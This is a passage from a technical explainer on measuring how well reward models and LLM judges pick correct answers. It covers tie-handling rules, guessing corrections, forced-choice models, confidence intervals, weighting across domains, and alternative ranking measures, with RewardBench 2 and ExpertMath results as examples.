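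Shuffling makes the measurement fair, but the judge's choices still vary with the order as much as before. The tester can get a more consistent choice by running the same set in several orders and combining the results. Four candidates have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so the tester might instead rotate the list until each candidate has been in each position once. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) warns that combining outputs this way adds a lot of computation.

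How the tester combines the runs also affects accuracy. If a judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, the two verdicts cancel out. But if the judge gave A a probability of 90% the first time and 45% the second, the average is 67.5%, which favours A. Using the same Llama 3.1 8B answers on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues got an accuracy of 56.7% by combining the verdicts and 73.1% by averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict.

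When several judges rank the same list, the rule for merging their rankings also affects the result. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models rank one another's answers, which were anonymised and in random order. Most ways of merging the six rankings gave an average correlation with human rankings between 0.29 and 0.37, but instant-runoff voting, which is used in political elections, gave −0.15.

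Rating each answer alone removes the order of the candidates from the prompt, but the order within the rubric remains. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), rearranging a rubric can change which answer ranks first. This happened in 21% to 38% of cases even for the least biased judge in the study.

### Two attempts for each judge

RewardBench 2 runs every LLM judge in two modes. In one, the judge reads all four candidates and picks the best. In the other, it rates each candidate separately from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated candidate counts as its pick. Malik and colleagues report the better result for each model, on the grounds that there is no agreed best way to prompt a judge and each model should get its best chance.

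That favors the judges and makes their scores harder to compare. Suppose judge X gets 78% by rating and 70% by picking, while judge Y gets 72% and 76%. X leads the leaderboard, 78% to 76%, but Y is six points better at picking, so Y is the better choice for someone who plans to have the judge pick from a list. The main results table marks the LLM judges with an asterisk but doesn't show which mode produced each score.

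Taking the better of two results also slightly favours the judges over ordinary reward models, which have only one result. If both modes were equally accurate and their errors independent, the higher result would exceed the true accuracy by about 0.56 standard errors on average, or roughly half a percentage point with 1,865 questions and an accuracy near 75%. Both modes are tested on the same questions, so the advantage from luck is probably smaller. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a judge, scored only half a point below the reward model just above it (79.5% against 80.0%). A tester could avoid the problem by choosing each judge's mode on a separate set of questions or by publishing both results.

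### Ties

Four plausible answers are hard to separate on a scale of 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several candidates the same rating. The tester then has to decide how to score a tie for first place.

A judge that gives every candidate 8 out of 10 provides no basis for choosing between them, so its accuracy depends entirely on the rule for handling ties.

| Rule for a tie that includes the correct answer | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
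|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Give half credit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share the credit among the tied candidates | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Break the tie at random | 50% on average | 25% on average | 10% on average |
| Take the first in the list, with the correct answer always first | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Common functions for finding a maximum return the first one when several values are equal, so a tester who stores the correct answer first in every set and forgets about ties will give this judge a perfect score.

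Half credit for a tie works for pairs, where it equals the chance level, and Wang and colleagues use it there. With more candidates it is too high, since a judge that can't tell ten answers apart would get 50% on a test where guessing gets 10%. RewardBench 2 instead divides the credit equally among the tied answers. A judge gets 0.5 if it ties the correct answer with one flawed answer, 0.33 with two, and 0.25 with all three. This equals the average result of breaking the tie at random, but it doesn't vary between runs. On 200 questions with four candidates each, random tie-breaking would give the all-8 judge 25% on average, but a single run could easily be three points higher or lower.

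For a less extreme case, take 100 questions with four candidate answers each. The judge gives the correct answer the highest score on 40 questions, ties it for highest with one flawed answer on 20, ties all four on 20, and scores a flawed answer above the correct one on the remaining 20. Its accuracy is 40% if ties count as wrong, 55% with shared credit, and 60% with half credit.

Shared credit is the best default for a scorer that will select answers, because the software has to return something and will do no better than chance among tied candidates. Counting ties as wrong measures how often the correct answer alone gets the top score. That can be useful to know, but the result is not comparable with the chance level. A judge that gives every answer an 8 is exactly as useful as guessing, yet it scores far below chance under this stricter rule.

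The tie rule matters for RewardMATH, where most LLM judges scored near zero because they gave correct and incorrect solutions the same rating. Kim and colleagues required the correct solution to score higher than all nine flawed ones, so a tie counted as a failure. If tied solutions had shared the credit, a judge that rated all ten alike would have scored 10%, the same as guessing. The near-zero scores therefore mean that the ratings were almost useless for choosing a solution, not that the judges preferred wrong answers. The strict rule also widens the gap between LLM judges and ordinary reward models, whose decimal scores seldom tie.

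### Getting more out of a rating

A judge can give two answers the same rating even when its probabilities favor one of them. Before it outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible rating, and the usual procedure keeps only the most likely one. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5. Both answers get an 8, but their mean ratings are 8.4 and 6.8.

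Wang and colleagues compared the two procedures across four judges, two benchmarks and several kinds of prompt. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, switching to the mean raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties account for nearly all of this improvement. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs. On those pairs, the mean favoured the right answer 72% of the time, compared with the 50% given by half credit. That 22-point gain adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, close to the four observed. For Llama, which had ties on 35% of pairs and 69% accuracy on them, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

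A finer rating scale is a less reliable way to reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues let the judges rate from 1 to 99, ties between the most likely ratings fell from 35% to 24% for Llama but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

The mean requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it helps less when the judge writes out its reasoning first. The written reasoning usually settles the rating, so nearly all the probability falls on one number. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers one at a time, the mean added 4.0 points without written reasoning and 2.3 points with it. Newer judges tend to reason at much greater length than GPT-4o did, so they may gain less. All of these tests used pairs, so they don't show whether the mean would help the judges that failed on RewardMATH's larger sets.

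## Calculating the accuracy and its uncertainty

Once the scorer has made its choices, the calculation is an average. Suppose the test has n candidate sets. In set i, one or more candidates share the highest score, and the credit x_i is the share of those candidates that are fully correct. The choice-ranking accuracy is

A = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n.

Without ties, every x_i is 1 or 0, and A is the share of sets on which the scorer chose a fully correct answer. Fractions appear only when correct and flawed answers tie for first place, and they make up about 2% of the results on a Stanford data page for the benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

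### Chance level and the correction for guessing

A scorer that picks at random from k candidates, c of them correct, is right with probability c/k. That is 25% for one correct answer among four, 10% for one among ten, and 50% for three among six. If k or c varies between sets, the chance level for the whole test is the average of c/k over the sets.

The score expected by chance also depends on what counts as a pass. Suppose a judge can read only two answers at a time, so the tester splits each four-candidate question into three comparisons and passes the judge only if the correct answer wins all three. A judge that tossed a coin each time would pass 12.5% of the questions, not 25%. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. With three right and three wrong answers, a random ranking would meet that requirement 5% of the time.

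To compare tests with different chance levels, researchers often rescale the accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected accuracy = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

An accuracy of 70% on four candidates becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%. An accuracy of 80% on pairs becomes (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, which is also 60%.

The formula assumes that the scorer identifies the correct answer to a share g of the questions and picks at random, with equal probability, among all k answers on the rest. This gives A = g + (1 − g)/k, and solving for g gives the correction. Real scorers rarely choose this evenly. When they fail, they often favor a particular flawed answer, perhaps because it is longer or sounds more confident.

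A scorer might reliably pick the correct answer on 60% of questions and always pick the same well-written error on the other 40%. With four candidates it scores 60%, which the correction lowers to 47%, although none of its correct picks were guesses. The same scorer also scores 60% in a pairwise test against that error, but the correction lowers this to 20%. If it picked such errors more often, its corrected accuracy could be negative.

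The correction can't change the order of scorers on a single test with a fixed k. It matters only when comparing formats, and those comparisons depend on the guessing model being roughly right.

### From pairwise accuracy to larger sets

Pairwise accuracy says something about how a scorer will do on larger sets, though less than one might hope. Let S be the score of the correct answer, and suppose the flawed answers' scores are independent draws from a distribution F, where F(s) is the probability that a flawed answer scores below s. Ignore ties. The correct answer then beats one flawed answer with probability F(S), and it beats all k − 1 of them with probability F(S)^(k−1). Averaging over the possible values of S gives the pairwise accuracy a and the k-way accuracy A_k:

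a = E[F(S)]

A_k = E[F(S)^(k−1)]

Since F(S) lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power can't make it larger, so A_k is at most a. The lower limit comes from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Therefore

a^(k−1) ≤ A_k ≤ a.

A scorer with a pairwise accuracy of 90% can have a choice-ranking accuracy from 72.9% to 90% with four candidates, and from 38.7% to 90% with ten.

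Where the scorer falls in that range depends on how its mistakes are spread across questions. At the bottom, every correct answer scores higher than exactly 90% of flawed answers, so each extra candidate is another chance for a flawed answer to win. At the top, the correct answer beats every flawed answer on 90% of questions and loses to all of them on the other 10%, so extra candidates make no difference. The know-or-guess model falls in between. A scorer that always ranks the correct answer first on 80% of questions and picks at random on the rest gets 90% on pairs, 85% on four candidates and 82% on ten.

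### The forced-choice model

Psychologists have long studied the same problem with people in place of scorers. In an m-alternative forced-choice experiment, a person might hear m bursts of noise and have to say which one contains a faint tone. In signal detection theory, each burst produces an internal response, and the person picks the burst with the strongest response. A tester applies the same rule to a reward model by taking the highest-scored answer as the model's choice.

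The standard version assumes that the responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the tone raises the average response by d′ ("d-prime") standard deviations. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, tabulated the resulting accuracies from

A_k = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below x. It is the expression E[F(S)^(k−1)] again, with normal curves filled in. For pairs it simplifies to a = Φ(d′/√2).

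The table below gives the model's predictions, with the range that independence alone allows in brackets.

| Pairwise accuracy (k = 2) | d′ | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.74 | 47% (34–70%) | 26% (4–70%) |
| 80% | 1.19 | 61% (51–80%) | 40% (13–80%) |
| 90% | 1.81 | 78% (73–90%) | 61% (39–90%) |
| 95% | 2.33 | 88% (86–95%) | 77% (63–95%) |

Under this model, an accuracy of 70% on four candidates implies a d′ of 1.49, which would give about 85% on pairs. The scorer with 70% on four candidates is therefore better than the one with 80% on pairs, although the correction for guessing gives both 60%.

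For values outside the table, Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, gives an approximation that works on a pocket calculator:

d′ ≈ (0.86 − 0.085 ln(k − 1)) × ln((k − 1)A / (1 − A)).

For up to 11 candidates and a d′ of up to 3, its error is less than two percentage points of accuracy.

We can test whether the normal model fits language-model scorers by comparing its predictions with measured results. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, ran several scorers on RewardBench 2 in both formats, once with all four candidates and once with the correct answer against each flawed one in turn. The results exclude the Ties domain.

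| Scorer | Pairs | Four candidates, predicted | Four candidates, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model | 95.0% | 88% | 87.6% |
| CLM-v0.1-8B, which scores answers by similarity | 59.3% | 34% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, an LLM judge | 82.7% | 65% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, an LLM judge | 75.8% | 55% | 67.5% |

The fit is close for the reward model and CLM, but poor for the two judges, which score 8 and 12 points higher than predicted. The judges read all four answers in one prompt, so their choice among four doesn't come from the same scores as their verdicts on pairs. The know-or-guess model fits the judges better, predicting 74% for the larger and 64% for the smaller.

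*Diffusion Reward Models* provides another check on the normal model, using preference data instead of correctness labels. Its scorer's accuracy on helpfulness falls from 80.0% with two candidates to 68.2% with three, where the normal model predicts 69%. On harmlessness, accuracy falls from 74.5% to 62.5%, where the normal model predicts 61%. The normal model seems a decent first guess for scorers that rate each answer alone, but this is based on only a handful of cases.

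The shape of the score distributions also affects how much accuracy falls as options are added. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives an example in which the signal and the noise have different spreads, and an ideal observer's accuracy falls from 74% with two options to 58% with four. If the spreads were equal, an observer with 74% accuracy on two options would have only 52% on four.

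### Where independence fails

The flawed answers in a set need not share one distribution, but the assumption of independence is harder to drop. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* gives the general formula, in which each wrong option has its own distribution and a product of their probabilities replaces the power.

Flawed answers to one question often contain the same mistake, especially if one model wrote them all. A scorer will usually either detect that mistake in all of them or miss it in all of them. The extra candidates then add little difficulty, so the k-way accuracy stays close to the pairwise accuracy.

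The opposite can happen if a tester deliberately includes a different trap in each flawed answer. Suppose there are nine flawed candidates, and each fools the scorer on a different tenth of the questions. The scorer wins 90% of its pairs but picks the correct answer in only 10% of the sets, far below the 38.7% that independence guarantees. Without independence, the lower limit drops to

1 − (k − 1)(1 − a),

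or to zero if that is negative. The upper limit still holds for any scorer that gives each answer a fixed score, because beating all the flawed answers includes beating each one.

Some scorers don't give each solution a fixed score. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a verifier that estimates whether each solution is correct partly from the other solutions, including how many of them reached the same result. When choosing among 64 solutions to hard maths problems, it improved accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines. Removing one flawed solution can change the scores of all the rest, so testers would learn little about the verifier's performance on 64 solutions from pairwise comparisons and have to measure accuracy at the set size they care about.

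### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of questions, and another sample of similar questions would give a somewhat different accuracy. If the sets are independent and ties are rare, the standard error is

SE = √(A(1 − A)/n),

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. RewardBench 2 has 183 maths prompts. For a scorer that gets 70% of them right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 183) = 3.4 points, so the interval is about ±6.6 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be 64% or 76%.

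Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, and narrowing it to ±2 points at 70% accuracy takes about 2,000 questions.

The simple formula is unreliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives a scorer that gets 20 out of 20 right an interval of ±0, even though the scorer could still make mistakes on other examples. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives 84% to 100%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses it for a judge's verdicts on 40 pairs of texts. One side won 17 of them, and the interval for its win rate runs from 28.5% to 57.8%, which includes 50%, so the result doesn't establish which side the judge preferred.

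Both formulas treat every result as independent. The results aren't independent if a tester splits each four-candidate set into three pairs, because the three pairs share a question and a correct answer. In the worst case the three results always agree, and an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Nandakishore avoids the problem with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, which keeps all the pairs from a prompt together. The software draws prompts at random with replacement until it has a new test of the same size, recalculates the accuracy, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

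These intervals account only for chance in which questions were included in the test. They don't account for wrong labels, or for how the accuracy might change with a different prompt for the judge or a second training run of the same reward model.

### Comparing two scorers

Malik and colleagues report that on the maths prompts of RewardBench 2, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.6% and the judge LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b scored 72.7%, or about 142 and 133 correct choices out of 183. If the two had been tested on separate samples of 183 questions, the difference would be 4.9 points with an interval of ±8.8, which is too wide to tell which was better.

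Because both scorers answered the same questions, we can compare them more precisely with McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help to separate them. If the scorers were equally good, the disagreements should split about evenly between them, like coin tosses.

How strongly a lead of nine questions favors Skywork depends on how many questions the scorers disagreed on, which the totals don't show. Suppose they disagreed on 15, with Skywork right on 12 and LMUnit on 3. Fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven only 3.5% of the time, so this would be decent evidence that Skywork is better. If they instead disagreed on 49 and split them 29 to 20, coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 25% of the time.

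A leaderboard that publishes only percentages therefore omits the question-by-question results needed for the paired test. For RewardBench 2, the Stanford page provides these results for 188 scorers on 1,824 items, so anyone can run the test.

In Nandakishore's experiment, retraining the parts of CLM that make its decisions raised its accuracy on four candidates from 35.1% to 38.7%, measured on roughly 1,230 prompts. Treating the two results as separate samples would give an interval of about ±3.8 points around the 3.6-point gain, just wide enough to include zero. But the improvement was statistically significant in the paired analysis.

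Comparing many scorers also means that some will come out ahead by luck. If ten scorers had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best would on average score 1.5 standard errors above that accuracy. Testing the scorers on the same questions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Nandakishore corrected for the number of comparisons using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant.

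### Averaging domains of unequal size

RewardBench 2's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain contains. Focus has 495 prompts and precise instruction following has 160, so one instruction-following prompt affects the overall score about as much as three Focus prompts.

This weighting can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averages 79.5%, against 78.4% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Gemini leads by about 12 points on both maths and precise instructions, which are small domains, while Skywork leads by 16 points on Focus, the largest domain. If every prompt counted equally, Skywork would lead by 84% to 80%.

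Weighting domains equally makes sense if each domain represents an equally important skill, and weighting prompts equally makes sense if the mix of prompts resembles the intended use. The number of prompts left after filtering is a poor guide to a domain's importance or its share of the intended use, so a developer with a particular use in mind would do better to choose their own weights.

The plain average is also less precise than the total of 1,865 prompts suggests. Its standard error is

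SE = (1/6) √(SE_1² + SE_2² + … + SE_6²),

which small domains dominate. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 84.1%, the interval comes to about ±2.1 points. (This treats the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy. It actually combines accuracy with a check on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.) Maths, precise instructions and Ties hold 24% of the prompts and contribute about 90% of the variance.

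An average can also hide a large drop in one domain. *VERA* (2026) adapts LLM judges without dedicated safety training. After adaptation, the smaller judge's accuracy on the safety prompts of RewardBench 2 fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, while its average over all domains fell only from 66.9% to 65.2%. The larger judge's safety accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.3%, while its average rose slightly.

### Reading the RewardBench 2 scores

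The table combines scores from *Skill-RM*, published in June 2026, with some from Malik and colleagues. Skill-RM is itself a judge that follows a fixed evaluation procedure, looking up criteria and running checks where they apply.

| Scorer | Kind | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B, plus material for each question | LLM judge with tools | 86.0% |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | LLM judge with tools | 85.0% |
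| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1% |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | LLM judge with rubrics | 82.3% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | LLM judge | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | LLM judge | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 64.9% |

The judge in the top row could consult material specific to each question, such as reference answers or the output of a checking program, so its score is not fairly comparable with the others. Among the remaining rows, Skill-RM leads Skywork by 0.9 points. Nine more correct choices among the 160 precise-instruction prompts would produce that lead, and each score has an interval of about two points either way. Without the paired results, the two are best treated as tied. Skywork is also a far smaller model that processes each answer once, so it would need less compute.

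The 3.9-point gap between Skill-RM and plain Qwen3.5-27B is more convincing. Both use the same underlying model, prompts and settings, and the gap exceeds even the unpaired interval of about three points. Adding the general evaluation material directly to the prompt, without Skill-RM's procedure, lowered the score to 77.7%, so the benefit did not come simply from having more information.

Small differences between tables matter little. Malik and colleagues report 78.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, while *Skill-RM* and *Diffusion Reward Models* report 78.2%. Larger differences can come from different scoring rules. *VERA*, for example, scores Ties by which answer the judge selects and ignores the margins, and warns that its Ties results and averages are not directly comparable with the published ones.

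Results for single domains need the most caution. *BiArbiter* (2026), a November paper on a four-billion-parameter scorer, highlights the scorer's 44.4% on precise instructions, against 41.9% for Claude Opus 4. With 160 prompts, that is 71 correct choices against 67, and the interval around either score is nearly ±8 points. The scorer's lead on Focus, 95.6% to 86.2% over 495 prompts, is much too large for the choice of questions to explain. But Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are no newer, so these scores are weak evidence of how a small scorer compares with the strongest judges of late 2026.

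## What other ranking measures show that accuracy does not

Two scorers can have the same choice-ranking accuracy and still differ in ways that matter to their users. Accuracy does not reflect the order of the other candidates or the size of the scores. It also counts all wrong choices equally, whether the chosen answer leaves out a detail or recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. Because every candidate set includes a correct answer, the test does not measure whether a scorer can detect when none of the candidates is good enough.

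### Reciprocal rank, recall and AUC

Suppose a question has six candidates, three correct and three flawed, and two invented scorers rank them like this.

| Rank | Scorer R | Scorer S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | Flawed |
| 3 | Correct | Flawed |
| 4 | Flawed | Flawed |
| 5 | Correct | Correct |
| 6 | Flawed | Correct |

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked correct answer. R's highest-ranked correct answer is second, so its reciprocal rank is 1/2. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average over all the questions.

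Recall at k is the share of the correct answers that appear in the top k places. R has two of the three correct answers in its top three, so its recall at 3 is 2/3.

AUC is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random flawed one, with ties counted as half. Three correct and three flawed answers make nine pairs. R's correct answers in second and third place each outscore two flawed answers, and the one in fifth place outscores one, so R's AUC is 5/9.

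| Measure | Scorer R | Scorer S | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Reciprocal rank | 50% | 100% | 71% |
| Recall at 3 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| AUC | 56% | 33% | 50% |

S scores higher on the two measures that depend only on the first correct answer, and R scores higher on the two that count all the correct answers. S is the better choice for software that returns a single answer, while R would be more useful to an expert who has time to read three.

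The last column shows that reciprocal rank can be high by chance. A random order has a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 71% here because one of the correct answers usually lands near the top, so an MRR of 75% on sets like these would be barely better than guessing. Even with only one correct answer among four, a random order averages 52%.

When a set has only one correct answer, AUC is the same as pairwise accuracy, and recall at k records whether that answer is in the top k. Reciprocal rank penalises a lost place more heavily near the top of the ranking, whereas AUC penalises every lost place equally. With ten candidates, moving the correct answer from first place to second lowers reciprocal rank by 50 points and AUC by 11. Moving it from ninth to tenth lowers reciprocal rank by 1 point and AUC again by 11. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) therefore suits a user who reads from the top and stops at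 the first good answer, while AUC suits a developer who filters training data and cares about every answer that gets through.

### A test on research mathematics

*Judging What We Cannot Solve*, which introduced the ExpertMath dataset in February 2026, provides the most informative comparison of these measures. Mathematics faculty wrote the dataset's 70 research-level problems, in fields such as representation theory, geometry and homotopy theory, along with 122 variants. Each original problem comes with the expert's solution and nine written by language models, four correct and five flawed. Reviewers compared the final answer in each model-written solution with the expert's and then read the derivation, so a correct label covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

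Flaws in solutions to such problems are hard to catch by reading alone, so the researchers built Consequence-Based Utility, a scorer that rates a solution by how much it helps a model with related problems.

1. An expert writes one or two "neighbourhood questions", variants that become straightforward to anyone who understands the original problem. Their answers are known.
2. The software gives a language model the original problem and one candidate solution as a worked example.
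3. The model tries to solve a neighbourhood question.
4. The software compares the model's final answer with the known one and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
5. After many attempts, the average of these results becomes the candidate's score. If 48 of 64 attempts succeed, the score is 0.75.
6. The software repeats this for every candidate and ranks them by score.

The baker's problem shows why this might work. A suitable neighbourhood question would give the baker three trays instead of two. Anyone who copied candidate C's method of adding trays to dozens would then get 5 bags instead of 7, while candidate A's method would still work.

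The scorer fails when the neighbourhood question is far too easy or far too hard for the model. In the same example, any current model would solve the three-tray version whichever candidate it had read, so all the candidates would score close to 1. If the question were far too hard, they would all score close to 0. The method needs questions that the model can solve with good guidance and usually can't solve without it.

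### How the measures disagree

The researchers used four language models both as LLM judges, rating each solution from 1 to 10, and as the solver in Consequence-Based Utility. Each judge rated every solution 64 times to match the compute used by Consequence-Based Utility. The table gives the results for three of these models and two reward models.

| Scorer | Acc@1 | Recall at 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
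| GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 67.2% | 76.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 62.6% | 80.0% | 69.5% |
| Utility with GPT-OSS-20B | 74.6% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| Utility with GPT-OSS-120B | 76.3% | 83.0% | 79.6% |
| Utility with Qwen3-235B | 73.4% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model | 36.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| AceMath-72B-RM, a reward model | 8.2% | 29.9% | 20.8% |

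Acc@1 is choice-ranking accuracy. Random choice would score 44% among the nine model solutions, or 50% with the expert's solution included.

The smaller GPT-OSS judge puts a correct solution first more often than the larger one, but the larger one has better recall and AUC. Qwen3-235B has the lowest accuracy of the three judges and the highest recall, so it would be the worst at picking one solution but the best at choosing a shortlist of five. The gaps between the two GPT-OSS judges may be due to chance. With 70 original problems, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the smaller judge's lead of 4.9 points amounts to three or four problems.

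Accuracy is also a misleading measure of how much the new scorer helps. For GPT-OSS-20B, switching from judging to utility adds only 2.5 points of accuracy, less than two problems' worth, but 10.2 points of AUC. For Qwen3-235B, the same switch adds 10.8 points of accuracy but only 1.9 points of AUC, and it lowers recall by 5.9 points.

The 8.2% for AceMath-72B-RM is far below chance, and its AUC shows that it gave the flawed solution the higher score in about four pairs out of five. Multiplying its scores by −1 would raise its AUC to 79.2%, nearly the best in the table, so the scores track something closely related to correctness, but in the wrong direction. The paper attributes the reward models' weak results to using less computation, since they scored each solution once instead of 64 times. But less computation should make the scores noisier and move the results towards chance, which doesn't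 explain a result this far below it. The researchers also had to extend the reward models' context windows to fit the long solutions, which may have distorted the scores.

Scorers may undervalue the experts' solutions, which are often terse. HumanWin measures how often the expert's solution scores above the average flawed solution. This never happened with AceMath-72B-RM, while GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution higher on 48.6% of problems as a judge and on 82.9% with the utility method. Accuracy can't reveal this weakness, because a judge that undervalues the expert's solution can still pass by choosing one of the four correct solutions written by models.

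To find out why the two methods disagreed, the researchers examined 112 flawed solutions that the GPT-OSS-120B judge had rated above average and the utility method had rated below average. GPT-5 Pro proposed the error labels and a mathematics PhD student confirmed them. Many solutions had more than one fault. Eighty skipped steps that a reader would need to rebuild the argument, and such a solution can convince a judge while giving a solver little to work with. Invalid reasoning appeared in 77, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions.

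On Daft-Math, an easier dataset of contest problems, the utility method was less accurate than the GPT-OSS-20B judge (85.6% against 93.5%). But the judge's AUC was only 69.1%, about the same as on ExpertMath, where its accuracy was 21 points lower. One likely reason is that more of the candidates were correct on the easier problems, which raises the chance of putting a correct answer first by luck but leaves the chance level of AUC at 50%.

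### Degrees of correctness

All the measures so far sort answers into correct and flawed, so they can't distinguish a slightly incomplete answer from a dangerous one. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (September 2026) uses eight classes instead. The table lists them from best to worst, with invented answers to the request "Name three cities in Europe", for which the reference answer is "Paris, Rome and Madrid".

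| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Madrid |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
| Alternative-correct | Oslo, Vienna and Athens |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, all of them capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| Invalid | Lima, Cairo and Tokyo |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities |

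The first three classes share the top grade. The eight classes form 28 pairs, and removing the three pairs within the top grade leaves 25 in which one class should outrank the other. For each pair, the researchers compare a metric's average score on the two classes and count a violation if the worse class scores at least as high. On the main test set, BLEU, the word-overlap metric, had 14 violations, COMET, a trained translation metric, had 9, and the researchers' own metric, CAP, had 4.

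CAP turns the reference and the candidate answer into full statements and estimates whether each follows from the other. It scores exact answers above invalid ones in 98% of pairs, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a choice test with only those two kinds of candidate.

CAP is much worse at ranking neighbouring classes. In comparisons of individual answers, it scored a correct answer with valid extra detail above a partial one in only 16% of pairs. This is because its formula puts 85% of the weight on whether the candidate's statement follows from the reference. The partial answer "Paris and Rome are in Europe" follows from the reference, but "Paris, Rome and Madrid are all capitals" doesn't, even though it is true, so CAP tends to score the partial answer higher.

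Similarity metrics can have the same trouble with close comparisons. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five language models' answers to Reddit questions by their similarity to people's replies. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the texts, clearly separated real answers from answers to a different question, but it gave the five models almost identical scores.

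The order of the eight classes is partly a matter of judgment, and the paper lets users reorder neighbouring classes to suit their purpose. For example, in a list of medicines that interact with a new prescription, a missing item could be worse than an unnecessary one. Most of the answers came from a model that the researchers had told to produce each class. On answers that three other models wrote without such instructions, CAP had between 2 and 6 violations.

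With graded labels, a tester can also calculate the average quality of the answers a scorer chooses. This can separate scorers that make the same number of mistakes, since a low error rate on pairs does not guarantee a small loss in quality. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, found that results based on one chosen answer were unstable and could change a great deal if the second-ranked answer was used instead. Their alternative, RETA, is the average quality of a scorer's highest-ranked fraction of answers divided by the average quality of all answers to the question. If the top tenth averages 7.2 out of 10 and all the answers average 6.0, RETA is 1.2, compared with 1 for random ranking.

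Chen and colleagues built their first benchmark from 100 prompts with 256 answers each and paid about $200 to have GPT-4 Turbo rate the answers. RETA averages over the top-ranked fraction of answers, which makes the result steadier but can hide the mistakes that matter most in selection. If an answer that exploits a weakness in the reward model ranks first out of 256, best-of-N selection returns it to the user, while RETA averages it with about 25 others.

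### The size of the gap

A scorer that gives a correct answer 0.91 and a flawed one 0.90 passes the choice test, but only narrowly. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* notes that small variations in how a model runs are more likely to change the result when the scores of good and bad answers are close together. The size of a gap means little without the model's range of scores, because reward models use different scales. A gap of 2 is large on a scale from 0 to 5 but small on one from −50 to 50.

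The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 avoids this problem by comparing gaps between scores from the same scorer. It requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, and it also checks whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Here are two invented scorers on the rainbow question.

| Answer | Scorer T | Scorer U |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 8.0 | 9.0 |
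| Green (correct) | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Violet (correct) | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

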